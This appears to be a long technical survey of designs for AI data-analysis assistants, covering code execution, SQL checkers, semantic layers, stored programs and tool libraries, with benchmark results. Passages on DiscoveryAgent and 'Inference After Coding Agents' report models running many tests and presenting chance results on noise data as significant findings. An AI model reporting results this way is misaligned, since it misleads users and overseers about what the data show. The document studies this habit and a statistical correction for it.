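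| Model | Faults, Python only | Effects, Python only | Effects, with precomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 51.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% | 53.1% |
| All six | 83.8% | 41.9% | 68.0% |

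With Python alone, the models found most faults but fewer than half of the effects. They got 51.0% of the effect questions right when the questions used statistical terms, but 32.8% when the questions described the same patterns in business language.

One of GPT-5.6 Luna's failures shows how a search can go wrong even when the code runs properly. The question was which two columns of a traffic table had the strongest joint effect. Luna compared several measures and chose the weather description and the month. These have 28 and 12 possible values, so the 1,000 rows are spread over 336 combinations, about three rows each. With so few rows in each, strong patterns can appear by chance. The planted pair was month and temperature, which Luna found once it had the precomputed statistics.

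Those statistics raised accuracy on effects by 26 points and left accuracy on faults almost unchanged. This suggests that even a model that can write any code benefits from some ready-made analyses. But the same team designed both the test and the aid, and most of its members are affiliated with a company called Intelligible. The fitted curves also suit the test because they describe single columns and pairs of columns, which is where the planted effects lie. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model with Python alone, gained only about six points, so stronger models may need less help.

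### When nobody says what to look for

Unlike most questions in *SleuthBench*, the tasks in *Searching for What Matters* (2026) don't hint at the kind of pattern to find. The assistant receives a table of one to ten million rows and the name of an outcome, and has to find what drives that outcome. The 15 tables contain 351 planted mechanisms in total. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines precision (the share of proposed findings that were right) and recall (the share of planted mechanisms found).

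A model that proposed hypotheses without running code scored 0.24, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant, scored 0.35. HypAgent, which the benchmark's creators built, scored highest at 0.49. It also queries the data through code, but it follows a set routine. After each discovery, it removes the variation that the discovery explains, so that strong effects don't keep hiding weaker ones. When HypAgent missed an effect, it had usually identified a relevant column but got the effect's shape or size wrong. All the model-based systems ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the test provides little evidence about the strongest models.

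In *TruthInsightBench* (2026), four coding assistants scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100 on open-ended research. They ran and documented their analyses competently, but their scientific judgement was weak, particularly in using controls and checking whether a result held up in other datasets.

A computational biologist who worked with *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) had a similar experience. The assistant tested many hypotheses quickly, and even the negative results helped show which directions deserved more work. But working with it was like supervising a new graduate student. In one round it assumed that all genes whose names start with "CD" were paralogs (genes that arose as copies of one another), which compromised the conclusion. It also tended to run many statistical tests and emphasise the results that passed strict filters.

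Stronger models still have that last habit, though they do well when the task is well defined. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.4 and GPT-6 Astra 81.0 on KramaBench, a set of data-processing tasks. But in *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave models simulated data with no real effects and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time.

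A result usually counts as significant if its p-value is at most 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. The 5% figure holds only if the analyst chose the test before seeing the data. Someone who tries 20 independent tests on pure noise has a 64% chance of at least one significant result, since 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that relies on an AI assistant's ability to start afresh, with no memory of its earlier work. They rerun the assistant on many subsamples of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. The multiplier *λ* is how often the assistant picks that analysis when the result looks favourable, divided by how often it picks that analysis overall. If there is no real effect, Bayes' rule implies that, given the assistant's choice of this analysis, the chance of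 a p-value as small as *p* is *λp*. With *λ* = 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. It requires many extra runs and works only if the assistant's way of choosing is reasonably stable.

A fixed library alone wouldn't prevent this kind of search. A model that can only filter, group and average can still try every column and report the most striking difference. Free-form code gives it many more things to try. Specifying the whole analysis beforehand would remove the problem, but as Gunsilius and colleagues note, it would also remove much of the flexibility that makes coding assistants useful.

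## Intermediate designs: restricted languages and programs approved once

Many systems keep part of that flexibility. Some let the model write any query in a restricted language that can do little except retrieve and summarise data. Others let the model write an ordinary program once, which somebody checks and software then reruns without the model. Both arrangements can still produce wrong answers, because a permitted query can answer the wrong question and a stored program can keep running after the data has changed.

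### How querychat answers a question

querychat adds a chat box to a dashboard, a page of tables and charts about one dataset. The description it sends the model includes column names, types, ranges and categories, according to Posit's *querychat*. For the six shop orders, the model would learn that the region is North or South and that amounts run from 50 to 500.

The next step depends on the request, as Posit's *Tools* explains. If the manager types "show only the paid orders", the model writes a SQL query and passes it to a tool that updates the dashboard. The query runs on the machine that hosts the app, and the five paid orders appear on the screen without going to the model. If the manager asks for the average sale by region, the model passes its SQL to a different tool, which gives the result to both the user and the model. The model then puts the result into words and, as Posit acknowledges,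 can misread it.

Developers who don't want the model to see any results can switch off the second tool. The manager could still get an average if a programmer had put one on the dashboard, because the dashboard recalculates its figures whenever the filter changes.

querychat blocks what Posit calls "obvious" commands for changing data, such as INSERT and DELETE. For a full guarantee, Posit advises developers to give it read-only access to the database. In his November 2025 keynote, Cheng called querychat transparent because users see every SQL query. It now collapses the card that holds the query behind a calculated answer, so a user has to click to see how the software got the average.

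### Checking a query before it runs

Software can also inspect the SQL itself. HeimdaLLM, an open-source library, parses each query, breaking it into its grammatical parts. A parser can distinguish a DELETE command from a customer comment that contains the word "delete".

In HeimdaLLM's example, a customer of a film-rental shop asks how much they have spent on films each month. The model's query joins the payments to the rentals and customers, and adds up the payments. The library then applies these checks:

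| What it checks | What happens to the film query |
|---|---|
| Type of statement | It must be a SELECT, which only reads data |
| Columns | The library removes two forbidden ones |
| Joins | The tables and matching conditions must be on an approved list |
| Identity | A condition must limit the results to this customer |
| Functions | `SUM` and the date function `strftime` are on the allow-list |
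| Number of rows | The library lowers the limit to 10 |

The last check can make the answer incomplete. The result has one row per month, so a customer who rented films in twelve different months would see only ten of those months. The query doesn't sort the months, so the database could return any ten. HeimdaLLM's developer also warned that, until an independent security audit was complete, nobody should use it on live systems without a careful risk assessment.

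Apache Airflow's *Natural language to SQL* describes a similar check in Airflow, a free tool for scheduling data jobs. Its SQL operator accepts SELECT and three commands that combine SELECT results, and it rejects queries containing more than one statement. It can also pause until a person approves the query. If that person edits the SQL, the software checks it again.

A related Airflow tool lets assistants query a database directly. Developers could give it a list of allowed tables, but the list limited only which tables the model could look up, so a query that named any other table would still run. Apache Airflow's *Changelog* (2026) records that a fix in June made the software parse each query and reject it if it reaches a table outside the list, even through a nested query.

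To make this reliable, the tool also rejects anything the list can't describe, including names in quotation marks. Another Airflow example uses a survey file whose column names are whole questions, such as "Which version of Airflow do you currently use?", and SQL requires quotation marks around such names. The stricter tool would presumably reject queries on that file until somebody renamed the columns. Even with the fix, Airflow advises developers to restrict permissions in the database itself.

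### A valid query can answer the wrong question

These checks control what a query may touch, but they don't establish that it answers the question. If the model forgets to exclude refunds, it might write:

```sql
SELECT region, AVG(amount) FROM orders GROUP BY region
```

This query only reads data, from an allowed table, with an allowed function. But it gives North 300 instead of 200. A checker could require `status = 'paid'` in every query on the orders, but then the manager couldn't ask how many orders were refunded.

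Human approval helps only if the reviewer sees what needs checking. Apache Airflow's *Ask Your Survey Anything* builds an assistant for a survey of 5,856 Airflow users. A person confirms the question, the model writes SQL, software runs it, and a person approves the result. The software removes the SQL before this final approval so that the reviewer can concentrate on the data.

The example question is how the use of AI to write Airflow code compares between users of versions 2 and 3. The query counts the respondents who gave each answer and leaves out anyone who skipped either question. A reviewer who sees only the counts can't tell that those people are missing. The two groups also differ in size, so comparing them requires converting the counts to percentages.

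### How a semantic layer builds the query

A semantic layer puts such decisions in a file that people maintain. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) gives some examples: revenue excludes cancelled orders, and inventory means the latest daily figure, not the sum of all the daily figures. Most entries are either measures, which are things to calculate, or dimensions, which are ways to group or filter them. The shop's file might contain:

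```yaml
measures:
  average_sale:
    description: average value of a paid order
    calculation: AVG(amount)
    condition: status = 'paid'
dimensions:
  region:
    description: sales region of the order
    column: region
```

When the manager asks for the average sale by region, the model requests `average_sale` by `region`, and software builds the SQL. The model can't include refunds by mistake, because the measure excludes them. But if the manager asks for the median sale, the software can't build the query until somebody adds that measure.

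In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) describe this division of labour in the product of dbt Labs, where they both work. The model picks metrics (dbt's name for these measures) and dimensions, and a program called MetricFlow writes the query, including the joins. They say the query is guaranteed to be correct if the model picks the right ones, which assumes that the definitions are right too. They also say that a model that writes its own SQL tends to fail by producing a plausible wrong number, while the semantic layer fails by producing an error message. That is true of the semantic layer when a measure is missing. But if the file also defined `average_order`, which includes refunds, and the model picked that, the manager would get 300 and no error.

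Some companies provide the definitions only as text. They give the model a document explaining what revenue means, and the model writes the SQL itself. According to *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), a measure that a person defined in advance fails when nobody anticipated the question, whereas a written rule can apply to new questions but fails when the model misapplies it.

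*GROUND* (2026) tested four models on a system that enforces its definitions in software. The enforced rules gave identical results for every model and run, but behaviour that depended on the model's judgement, such as noticing that a measure had no definition, still varied.

### Taking the joins away from the model

*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes a stricter version built for an insurance database. Joins in that database are easy to get wrong because one table records both who holds a policy and who sold it. A query that doesn't specify the role can run without error and count the wrong people.

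In Ai's system, the model never names a table or column. It works in these steps:

1. The model picks out phrases from the question, such as "total premiums" and "agent".
2. Software matches them to definitions and lists the approved routes between the tables, each under a label.
3. The model chooses from the list. It might have to decide whether to reach a policy's premium through its coverage or through the insured location.
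4. Software checks the plan, for example for a requested total that the model left out. If the plan fails, the model gets one fresh attempt.
5. Software writes the SQL, adds the condition for each role, and calculates each total separately before combining them.

Calculating totals separately solves the problem of North's two managers. Suppose someone asks for paid sales and the number of managers in each region. A query that joins the tables first has four rows for North, so it can report sales of 800 and four managers. If the software totals the orders (400) and counts the managers (2) before joining the results, both figures are right.

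Ai compared this system with GPT-5.6 Luna writing SQL directly, using the same model in both, on 38 questions with three runs each:

| Outcome | Model writes the SQL | Software builds the SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78 | 113 |
| Wrong, with no error message | 29 | 0 |
| Right on this data, probably by coincidence | 7 | 0 |
| No answer | 0 | 1 |

The 29 wrong answers show how often valid SQL can mislead, at least on a difficult database and without business definitions. Building the SQL in software may not explain why Ai's system did better, because only that system had the definitions. Ai also developed it while looking at these questions, and dropped six others from the comparison after seeing the outputs. Across all 44 questions, the system was right on all three runs for 38, compared with 22 for the model writing SQL directly. The model can still choose the wrong approved route.

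### Writing the program once

Airflow's survey example also has a monthly version that runs without human review. The question never changes, but the model writes new SQL for it every month. Metadata-Driven AI, a design by Pawlak and colleagues, avoids this repetition by storing checked programs and reusing them.

In their bird-strike example, the question is which five species caused the highest total damage and how many strikes each accounts for. The user's computer produces the 4-kilobyte description of the table and sends it to the model, but the rows stay on the computer. The description gives the range of each column of numbers, lists every value in a column with up to 50 different values, and gives three examples from any other text column.

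The model returns a short JavaScript program and the names of the two columns the program needs. The program runs in an isolated part of the user's browser. It finds that Canada geese cost the most, at $15.4 million over 190 strikes. The result goes to the user but not back to the model. Once satisfied, the user saves the program. When next year's file arrives, the application checks that both columns are there and runs the program again.

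The user's review matters because two of the five "species" in the result are "unidentified large birds" and "unidentified medium birds". A user who wants only identified species would have to ask for a new version. If nobody objects, the stored program will include these two categories every year.

Reuse keeps the method constant and also saves money. An assistant that starts over each year needs ten sessions to produce ten years of reports, while this design needs one, plus any corrections. The model may not need to be large, either. In a small test, an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop passed all three tasks, each of which was run three times.

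The design also works with a restricted language. The model can return a short specification instead of a program: group by species, count the strikes, add up the costs, sort by cost and keep five. Developers write one function to carry out these specifications, so no generated code runs. Pawlak and colleagues use this form for charts of city statistics, where the model only has to choose a chart type and an indicator from a catalogue.

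### When the data changes its units

If someone renames the cost column, the stored program stops before it can give a wrong answer. A change of units is harder to catch. If next year's file gives costs in thousands of dollars under the same heading, both columns are still present, so the program runs and reports a total of $15.4 million as $15,400.

A user who remembers last year's figure would probably notice, and the ranking would still be right if every cost changed in the same way. The danger is greater if only some airports switch to thousands, because their birds would drop down the list while the rest of the table looked normal. Similarly, if a program adds several years together, a year reported in thousands would add almost nothing to the total.

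Pawlak and colleagues suggest keeping the old description and comparing it with the new one. The highest cost in the original file was about $7 million, so a new maximum of about 7,000 should trigger a warning. They haven't tested this, and it would miss some changes. For example, if an organisation changed the meaning of a status code but kept the same set of codes, the two descriptions would match.

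They also argue that an assistant that writes new code each time adapts to such changes. That seems optimistic for a change of units, since the model would have to detect it in a column still labelled in dollars.

A better safeguard is to compare figures that should agree. In another of their examples, a stored program extracts investments from bank statements. Software checks whether each holding's quantity times its price matches the stated value, and a person compares each account's sum with the total printed on the statement. If only the prices changed units, the first check would fail. The bird-strike table may have no figures that can be cross-checked this way, though the stored program could at least compare each year's total with the previous one.

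### Four tests before a program goes live

For programs that will run thousands of times, one user's review may not be enough. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, require each program to pass four stages of validation:

1. **Security.** Software scans the code for dangerous patterns, such as commands built from untrusted text or passwords written into the program.
2. **Syntax.** Standard programming tools check that the code is well formed and handles the right types of data.
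3. **Execution.** The program runs on test data in a sandbox.
4. **Accuracy.** Software compares its output with answers already known to be right.

If a program fails, the model receives the error and tries again. It writes only 20 to 50 lines, which fit into a template that programmers have already tested. Five of the nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, the company behind the system.

They tested it on 400 requests that required choosing a function and supplying its inputs. The finished programs handled 384 correctly. The other 16 passed the first three stages but failed the fourth, which checks accuracy. Without that stage, they would have been deployed and returned wrong values. The security stage was less reliable, catching 15 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs.

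Somebody has to supply the known answers for the fourth stage, which is easy for a monthly report that staff used to prepare by hand but hard for a question nobody has answered before.

Writing a program costs more than answering one request directly, so it pays off only with repetition. If *G* is the number of tokens needed to write it, *D* the number a model uses to handle one request directly, and *C* the number the finished program uses per request, the costs are equal after

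*n* = *G* / (*D* − *C*)

requests. In the experiment, writing took 9,600 tokens, a direct answer took 552, and the finished program took none, which gives 9,600 / 552 ≈ 17. After 1,000 requests, the direct approach had used about 57 times as many tokens.

The calculation leaves out the work of specifying the task and preparing the known answers, which people do. It also holds only if the program doesn't call the model. If each run used 300 tokens, the break-even point would rise to about 38 requests.

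Some tasks need calls to a model. On scanned invoices, programs that relied on fixed text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, while programs that called a model to read each field extracted 80.0%, the same as the model on its own. Tables suit the approach better because their values are already in labelled columns. Neither test involved the kind of table analysis a sales manager would ask for, so the break-even figure of 17 is only a rough guide.

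### Matching freedom to the risk of missing a mistake

Cheng offers a way to choose between designs. He describes three ways of working with a model:

- **Constrain.** The developer gives the model a narrow job that it does well and resists adding features. querychat is the example.
- **Micromanage.** The user asks for one small change at a time and looks at each result. Cheng's example is a tool for adjusting charts, where anyone can see that the labels overlap or the points are too small.
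- **Deferred review.** The user lets the model work quickly, follows roughly what it is doing, and checks everything carefully before sharing it. This is how he meant people to use Databot.

He compares tools by how likely they are to make a mistake and how likely the user is to miss it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the share of answers that are wrong without the user noticing. A model can safely have more freedom when its mistakes are obvious. Suppose a chart tool that gives the model more freedom gets 20% of requests wrong, but users miss only one mistake in twenty. Then 1% of its charts contain an unnoticed mistake. If a more restricted query tool gets only 2% of requests wrong, but users miss four mistakes in five, then 1.6% of its answers contain an unnoticed mistake. So a restricted tool can mislead people more often than a freer one, even though it makes far fewer mistakes.

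This is a reason to keep the SQL visible and to state in words which orders an average includes. A manager can't tell from the figure 300 that it includes refunds.

Stored programs need stricter review because a missed mistake will recur on every run. That review is also more practical because the time it takes is spread over many runs. An hour spent checking a program that runs weekly for a year works out to little more than a minute per run. Deferred review, by contrast, depends on the user's discipline and expertise, according to Cheng, and unchecked work piles up while the exploration is going well.

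An organisation can combine these designs. Ai expects companies to use a strict system for questions their definitions cover and, in some cases, a freer one for the rest. Ganz and Perigaud recommend a semantic layer for figures that go to boards and auditors, with model-written SQL as the fallback for exploration. The assistant then needs to label each answer with the route that produced it, because a result such as "North 200" looks the same from both routes.

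## How many questions a fixed library can answer

How often an assistant needs a fallback depends on coverage, the share of users' real questions that the strict system can answer. The expressiveness theorem shows that a few operations can combine into many analyses, but only if somebody has defined the measures and connected the tables. dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, tested how much this preparation matters by comparing its product with a model that writes SQL freely.

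### Eleven insurance questions

Ganz and Perigaud gave language models 11 questions about claims, policies and premiums at an invented insurer, and ran each question 20 times. In one condition, the model received a description of the tables and wrote the SQL itself. In the other, it went through dbt's semantic layer, where MetricFlow writes the query. These are the results on the original tables:

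| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex writes SQL | Semantic layer, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight the layer could express | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Three it could not | 70.0% | 100% | 0% |
| All eleven | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% |

MetricFlow couldn't answer the three questions because of how the insurer stored its data. The database kept each fact in only one place, so an answer could require joining a long chain of tables, and MetricFlow builds chains only up to a certain length. The questions weren't especially hard, since GPT-5.3 Codex got all three right in every run by writing its own joins.

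Ganz and Perigaud then asked a language model to add the fewest data models (dbt's name for prepared tables) that would let the layer answer every question. It wrote three, which joined some of the tables in advance.

| All eleven questions | Model writes SQL | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, three data models added | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
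| GPT-5.3 Codex, three data models added | 84.1% | 100% |

The better tables helped both methods. With Sonnet, each gained 25.5 points, so the layer's lead stayed at about 8 points. With GPT-5.3 Codex, the lead grew to about 16.

The 72.7% shouldn't be read as an estimate of coverage. dbt Labs says in *Semantic Layer as the Data Interface for LLMs*, which describes the first version of the test in 2023, that it chose the questions closest to what it expected people to ask its layer. The 100% is no better as an estimate, because the language model designed the three extra tables around these same 11 questions. The SQL condition had an advantage too, because the description of all 15 tables fitted into the prompt, which wouldn't be practical with a large company's database.

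### An error message or a wrong number

On the original tables, the layer failed on 27% of the runs and free SQL on 36%. Ganz and Perigaud also argue for the layer because of how it fails. A user who gets an error message can ask an analyst, while a user who gets a plausible wrong number may put it in a report.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs *L*. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so it beats a refusal only if

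*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

The model needs to be right more than half the time if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and more than 90% of the time if the harm is nine times the benefit. Sonnet's 70% accuracy on the three uncovered questions would be good enough for a casual query but not for a figure going to the board.

This argument for the layer assumes that its failures are error messages. Ganz and Perigaud say that it "never silently returns wrong data", but their results leave room for doubt. Sonnet missed about 4 of its 220 runs through the layer even after the three data models made every question answerable. In a smaller comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 87% on the eight questions that the layer covered from the start. Each question was run five times, according to dbt Labs' *Comparing models and thinking effort*, so the score corresponds to 35 right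 out of 40 (87.5%), which is what would happen if one question failed every time. The post doesn't specify whether these misses were errors or wrong numbers, but wrong numbers are quite possible, since the model can pick the wrong metric.

The New AI Order's *How to make Semantic Layer work for Analytics Agents* counts the two kinds of failure separately. The newsletter's author, whose company makes an analytics assistant called nao, put 40 questions about the company's own data through dbt's layer and improved the set-up in stages:

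| Stage | Right | Unanswered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer written by Claude Code | 13% | 61% | 26% |
| Layer rebuilt using dbt's instructions, with the 40 questions as the target | 27% | 17% | 57% |
| Missing metrics and dimensions added | 47% | 5% | 48% |
| Better rules and descriptions, with SQL allowed as a fallback | 76% | 7% | 18% |
| Underlying tables extended | 82% | 11% | 8% |

In the second stage, the share of unanswered questions fell by 44 points, but the share of right answers rose by only 14 points, while the share of wrong answers rose by 31. Most of the newly covered questions therefore got wrong answers. The assistant wasn't yet allowed to write its own SQL at this stage, so the layer can return wrong data without warning.

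The causes were ordinary. "The last few weeks" could mean several different periods. Only paying customers had a price plan, but questions about paying users were answered without filtering on paying status. Several tables declared the same key, so the software joined them incorrectly.

The author's best assistant without a semantic layer got 86% of questions right, slightly more than the final version with one. The newsletter doesn't report how the other 14% divided between wrong answers and refusals. The company had only 12 tables, already cleaned and needing almost no joins, and the author suspects that the layer is worth adding only when the data is more complicated.

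### Restriction or written definitions?

With a semantic layer, people write down what the business's terms mean, and the model can no longer write its own SQL. In dbt's benchmark, the model that wrote SQL received the table structure but not the layer's metrics, so either change could explain the layer's lead.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* tests giving models definitions without restricting them to those definitions. Both authors work at Cube, which also sells a semantic layer. They gave three models 100 questions about a retail database, with one attempt per question. The models first saw only the structure of the 25 tables. Then they also saw a document of about 9,000 characters explaining measures and conventions, which they were free to ignore.

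| Model | Table structure only | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The gains of 17 to 23 points came largely from facts that the column names don't show. For example, the inventory table has a separate stock count for each day, and models without the document often added these counts together, giving stock levels about a thousand times too high. The data also ended in 2009, so a query for the last quarter before today returned nothing.

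Cube has an interest in showing that definitions matter, but this result doesn't depend on its software, because the definitions were supplied in a text file. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* suggests that enforcing the definitions would work even better, though it didn't test this. The analyst who wrote the file knew the dataset but had not seen the final questions. About 30% of answers were still wrong, many of them on questions that needed percentiles, correlations or other calculations the file didn't define.

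*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, by an independent researcher, more precisely separates the effect of definitions from that of the tools and rules supplied with them. It uses DABStep, a benchmark about card payments in which most of the hard questions concern fees. The researcher gave models tools for looking up definitions, a list of allowed tables and a ban on changing data, but blanked out every definition. This raised accuracy by 0 to 15 points over the bare tables, and restoring the definitions added another 26 to 36. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the hard questions was 37.0% with the bare tables, 51.2% with the definitions blanked out and 77.4% with them restored.

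Under one of the definitions, a blank in the fee table means "applies to every value". A query that treats the blank as unknown leaves out valid fee rules and gives an average fee of 0.353053 euros on a 50-euro payment instead of 0.352294. Models often missed this even with the original manual pasted into the prompt, and GPT-5.6 Sol got only 50.3% of the hard questions right with that prompt. Looking up one rule when it is needed seems to work better than reading 24,000 characters in advance. However, Cube reports an internal experiment, with few details, in which an assistant that had to search for the definitions did no better than a model without them.

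Both studies suggest that written definitions account for most of the gain. They don't show that restriction is useless, because the model could write any read-only query in both studies.

Muller-Molina's reply to dbt, *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (2026), reports 220 right answers out of 220 on dbt's 11 questions, without the three added data models. Muller-Molina writes for Bodo, a dbt competitor that develops PyDough, a restricted language for data queries. The model writes a short PyDough program that follows named relationships, such as from a policy to its premium, and software turns the program into SQL. As in dbt's layer, the model never writes a join. But it can combine the relationships and calculations freely, so nobody has to define a metric for each question.

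Most of the definitions came from the data. Before any questions arrived, software measured each column's blanks, range and common values, and a model wrote a description of the column from these figures. Four of the 11 questions even depended on a link through a table that was missing from the dataset, which the system had to work out from column names and values. For each question, the system then did the following:

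1. The model wrote five trial queries, each from a different version of the descriptions, to find the relevant columns.
2. It wrote three candidate programs.
3. Software ran all three and compared the results.
4. If the results disagreed, the model made one further call to choose between them.

This took about 11 model calls and cost 1.5 cents per question.

The result shows that a restricted system can cover the three questions dbt's layer couldn't. The obstacle was MetricFlow's limit on chains of joins, which another language might not have. The result doesn't show that PyDough is more accurate than dbt's layer, because Bodo used a different model, DeepSeek Pro, had it make several attempts, and ran the queries on a local copy of the data. Muller-Molina also gives dbt's best score as 98.2%, although dbt had published 100% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

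Running each of the 11 questions twenty times gives good evidence about those questions but little about any others. A system that always fails on one question in ten would still answer 11 randomly chosen questions without a mistake 31% of the time, since 0.9<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.31.

### Refuse, extend or fall back

When a question falls outside the library, the assistant can refuse it, developers can extend the library, or the model can fall back to writing code. The DABStep study allows a comparison of refusal and fallback on the same 332 hard questions. The researcher turned the written definitions into two views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. These views were enough to answer 176 of the questions, all correctly, but not the other 156.

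| GPT-5.6 Sol on 332 hard questions | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the views and refuse everything else | 176 | 0 | 156 |
| Model always writes SQL, with definitions | 257 | 75 | 0 |
| Use the views, then let the model write SQL | 266 | 66 | 0 |

The last row is calculated from the views' 176 right answers and the model's results on the remaining questions. The views' figures hold only if the assistant always picks the right view and fills it in correctly. The model's score is probably a few points too high because the researcher had to reconstruct the official answers.

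Using the fallback instead of refusing adds 90 right answers and 66 wrong ones. By the earlier formula, it is worth having if a wrong answer does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. Using the views first avoids only 9 wrong answers, because GPT-5.6 Sol got 167 of those 176 questions right with its own SQL. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the weakest model tested, the views would have avoided about 69 wrong answers.

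Refusing also takes judgement, and even the strongest model tested in *GROUND* sometimes failed to refuse when a question used an undefined measure.

Extending the library avoids both refusals and improvised code, but each addition tends to help fewer people than the last. DABStep's 450 questions fall into 113 types, and questions of the same type differ only in details such as the merchant or the month. The 12 most common types make up half of the questions, and the top 27 make up three quarters. If each type needed one program, the first 12 programs would each add about 4 percentage points of coverage, the next 15 about 1.7 each, and the last 86 about 0.3 each. Real questions may be less concentrated, because most of DABStep's questions are variations on a smaller set.

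Some additions need more than a new definition. The New AI Order had to add a column comparing each subscription's revenue with the previous month's before the layer could calculate how much monthly revenue a company lost from departing customers.

Language models can do part of this work, as dbt's three tables show. But Anthropic (2026) reports that its internal assistant for business data did worse with metric definitions that a model had written from raw tables and past queries than with a smaller set that people had curated. The model's definitions looked plausible but kept the ambiguities they were meant to remove. Joining tables in advance is a technical task that a test can check, but the business has to decide what counts as an active user.

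Anthropic also gives its assistant written guides to the company's data, which need regular updates. Accuracy on its internal tests fell from about 95% to 65% within a month as the guides went out of date. Now about nine in ten changes to its data models include an update to a guide. These guides help a model write queries, so letting the model write code doesn't remove the work of maintaining definitions, but it does avoid having to build and test a separate program for each type of question.

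Most companies that sell or use a semantic layer recommend some fallback, but they differ on how readily the model may use it. dbt Labs' *Answering Natural Language Questions with dbt*, a set of instructions for assistants, puts the semantic layer first, then lists several other routes, including SQL. It tells the assistant to "always exhaust options" before saying it can't answer. An assistant that follows this rule will seldom show the error message that dbt presents as the layer's main advantage.

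Anthropic's rule is stricter. The assistant must search the semantic layer first and may write its own SQL only if it finds no relevant metric or the query won't compile. The instructions also list reasons that don't justify writing SQL, such as "needs a join" (the layer already handles joins). Every answer ends with a note on where the data came from (the semantic layer, a curated table or raw data), how recent it is, and which team owns it.

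For questions asked in Slack, where many users can't judge a number themselves, Anthropic also limits the data. The assistant's account can read only tables that the data team has approved (Peng and Zhao, 2026, *Self-service data analytics in Slack*). The assistant can write its own queries on those tables, but it must tell the user if those tables don't contain the answer.

### Coverage of real questions

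Nobody appears to have published the share of real users' questions that a fixed library can answer, which would settle how much such a library gives up. Anthropic comes closest, because it tracks the fraction of its assistant's queries that go through the semantic layer. Peng and Zhao call this the most actionable number they have, but they don't report it. When it drops in some part of the business, either a guide has gone out of date or people have started asking something new.

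Even that number would differ from coverage, because a model can write SQL for a question that the layer could have answered. Anthropic says that Claude handles 95% of its business analytics queries with about 95% accuracy, but this includes answers from the fallback. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered 76.6% of 201 questions about the data warehouse of ClickHouse, a database company. This score measures correctness, not how many of the questions a fixed library could have expressed.

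A company could measure coverage by collecting questions before it builds a library and setting some aside until the library is finished. A reader of The New AI Order proposed such a test. The author replied that the 40 questions already included some that a basic layer couldn't answer, but by then the layer had been built to answer those 40.

The share of questions the assistant can answer would depend on when the company collected them. People who keep getting refusals may learn to ask only what the assistant can handle, or go back to asking an analyst. The share would then rise even if nobody had added an operation.

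## Which approach gives more correct answers

Even when a library covers a question, the assistant can get the answer wrong. Several experiments have compared models that write code with models that must use fixed operations on the same tasks, and the results conflict. In one, Python did better by 24 percentage points. In another, a language with 18 operations did better than Python by 40 points on the longer tasks. In a third, programs that people had approved beforehand were right every time, while models writing SQL were never right.

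Much of the conflict between results seems to come from how the models had to use the operations. Models lost the most accuracy when they had to call operations one at a time. Limiting them to a small set of operations reduced accuracy much less, and sometimes not at all, when they could write the whole analysis at once.

### Two tests that code won

The largest comparison is in *InData*, Duke University's proposal that models should analyse sensitive data only through vetted tools. It has 2,063 questions about 114 small tables. An easy question asks for Japan's highest water use per person. A hard one asks the model to drop rows with unusually fast groundwater depletion, keep the countries whose rainfall was below the 2018 median, then divide a high percentile of one column by a low percentile of another.

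The model had 100 tools. Ninety-three worked on tables, and each did about as much as one pandas function, for example filtering rows or averaging a column. They could read the original data but not change it. A tool that produced a new table saved it in a temporary file and returned only the file's name to the model. The other seven let the model do arithmetic on two numbers, report an answer or abandon the question.

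To find North's average paid sale, the model might first filter the orders for "paid" and receive the name of a file. It would then filter that file for "North", receive another file name, and request the average amount. It had to make exactly one call per turn. If it made several at once, the software rejected them all and prompted it to try again. It had 20 turns for an easy question, 30 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one.

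In the Python version, the model wrote one function that read the table and returned the answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did best with the tools on hard questions:

| gpt-oss-120b | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python | 98.8% | 98.4% | 94.0% |
| Calling tools | 97.3% | 89.2% | 69.6% |

All 15 models in the test, which were all open, did worse with tools on the hard questions.

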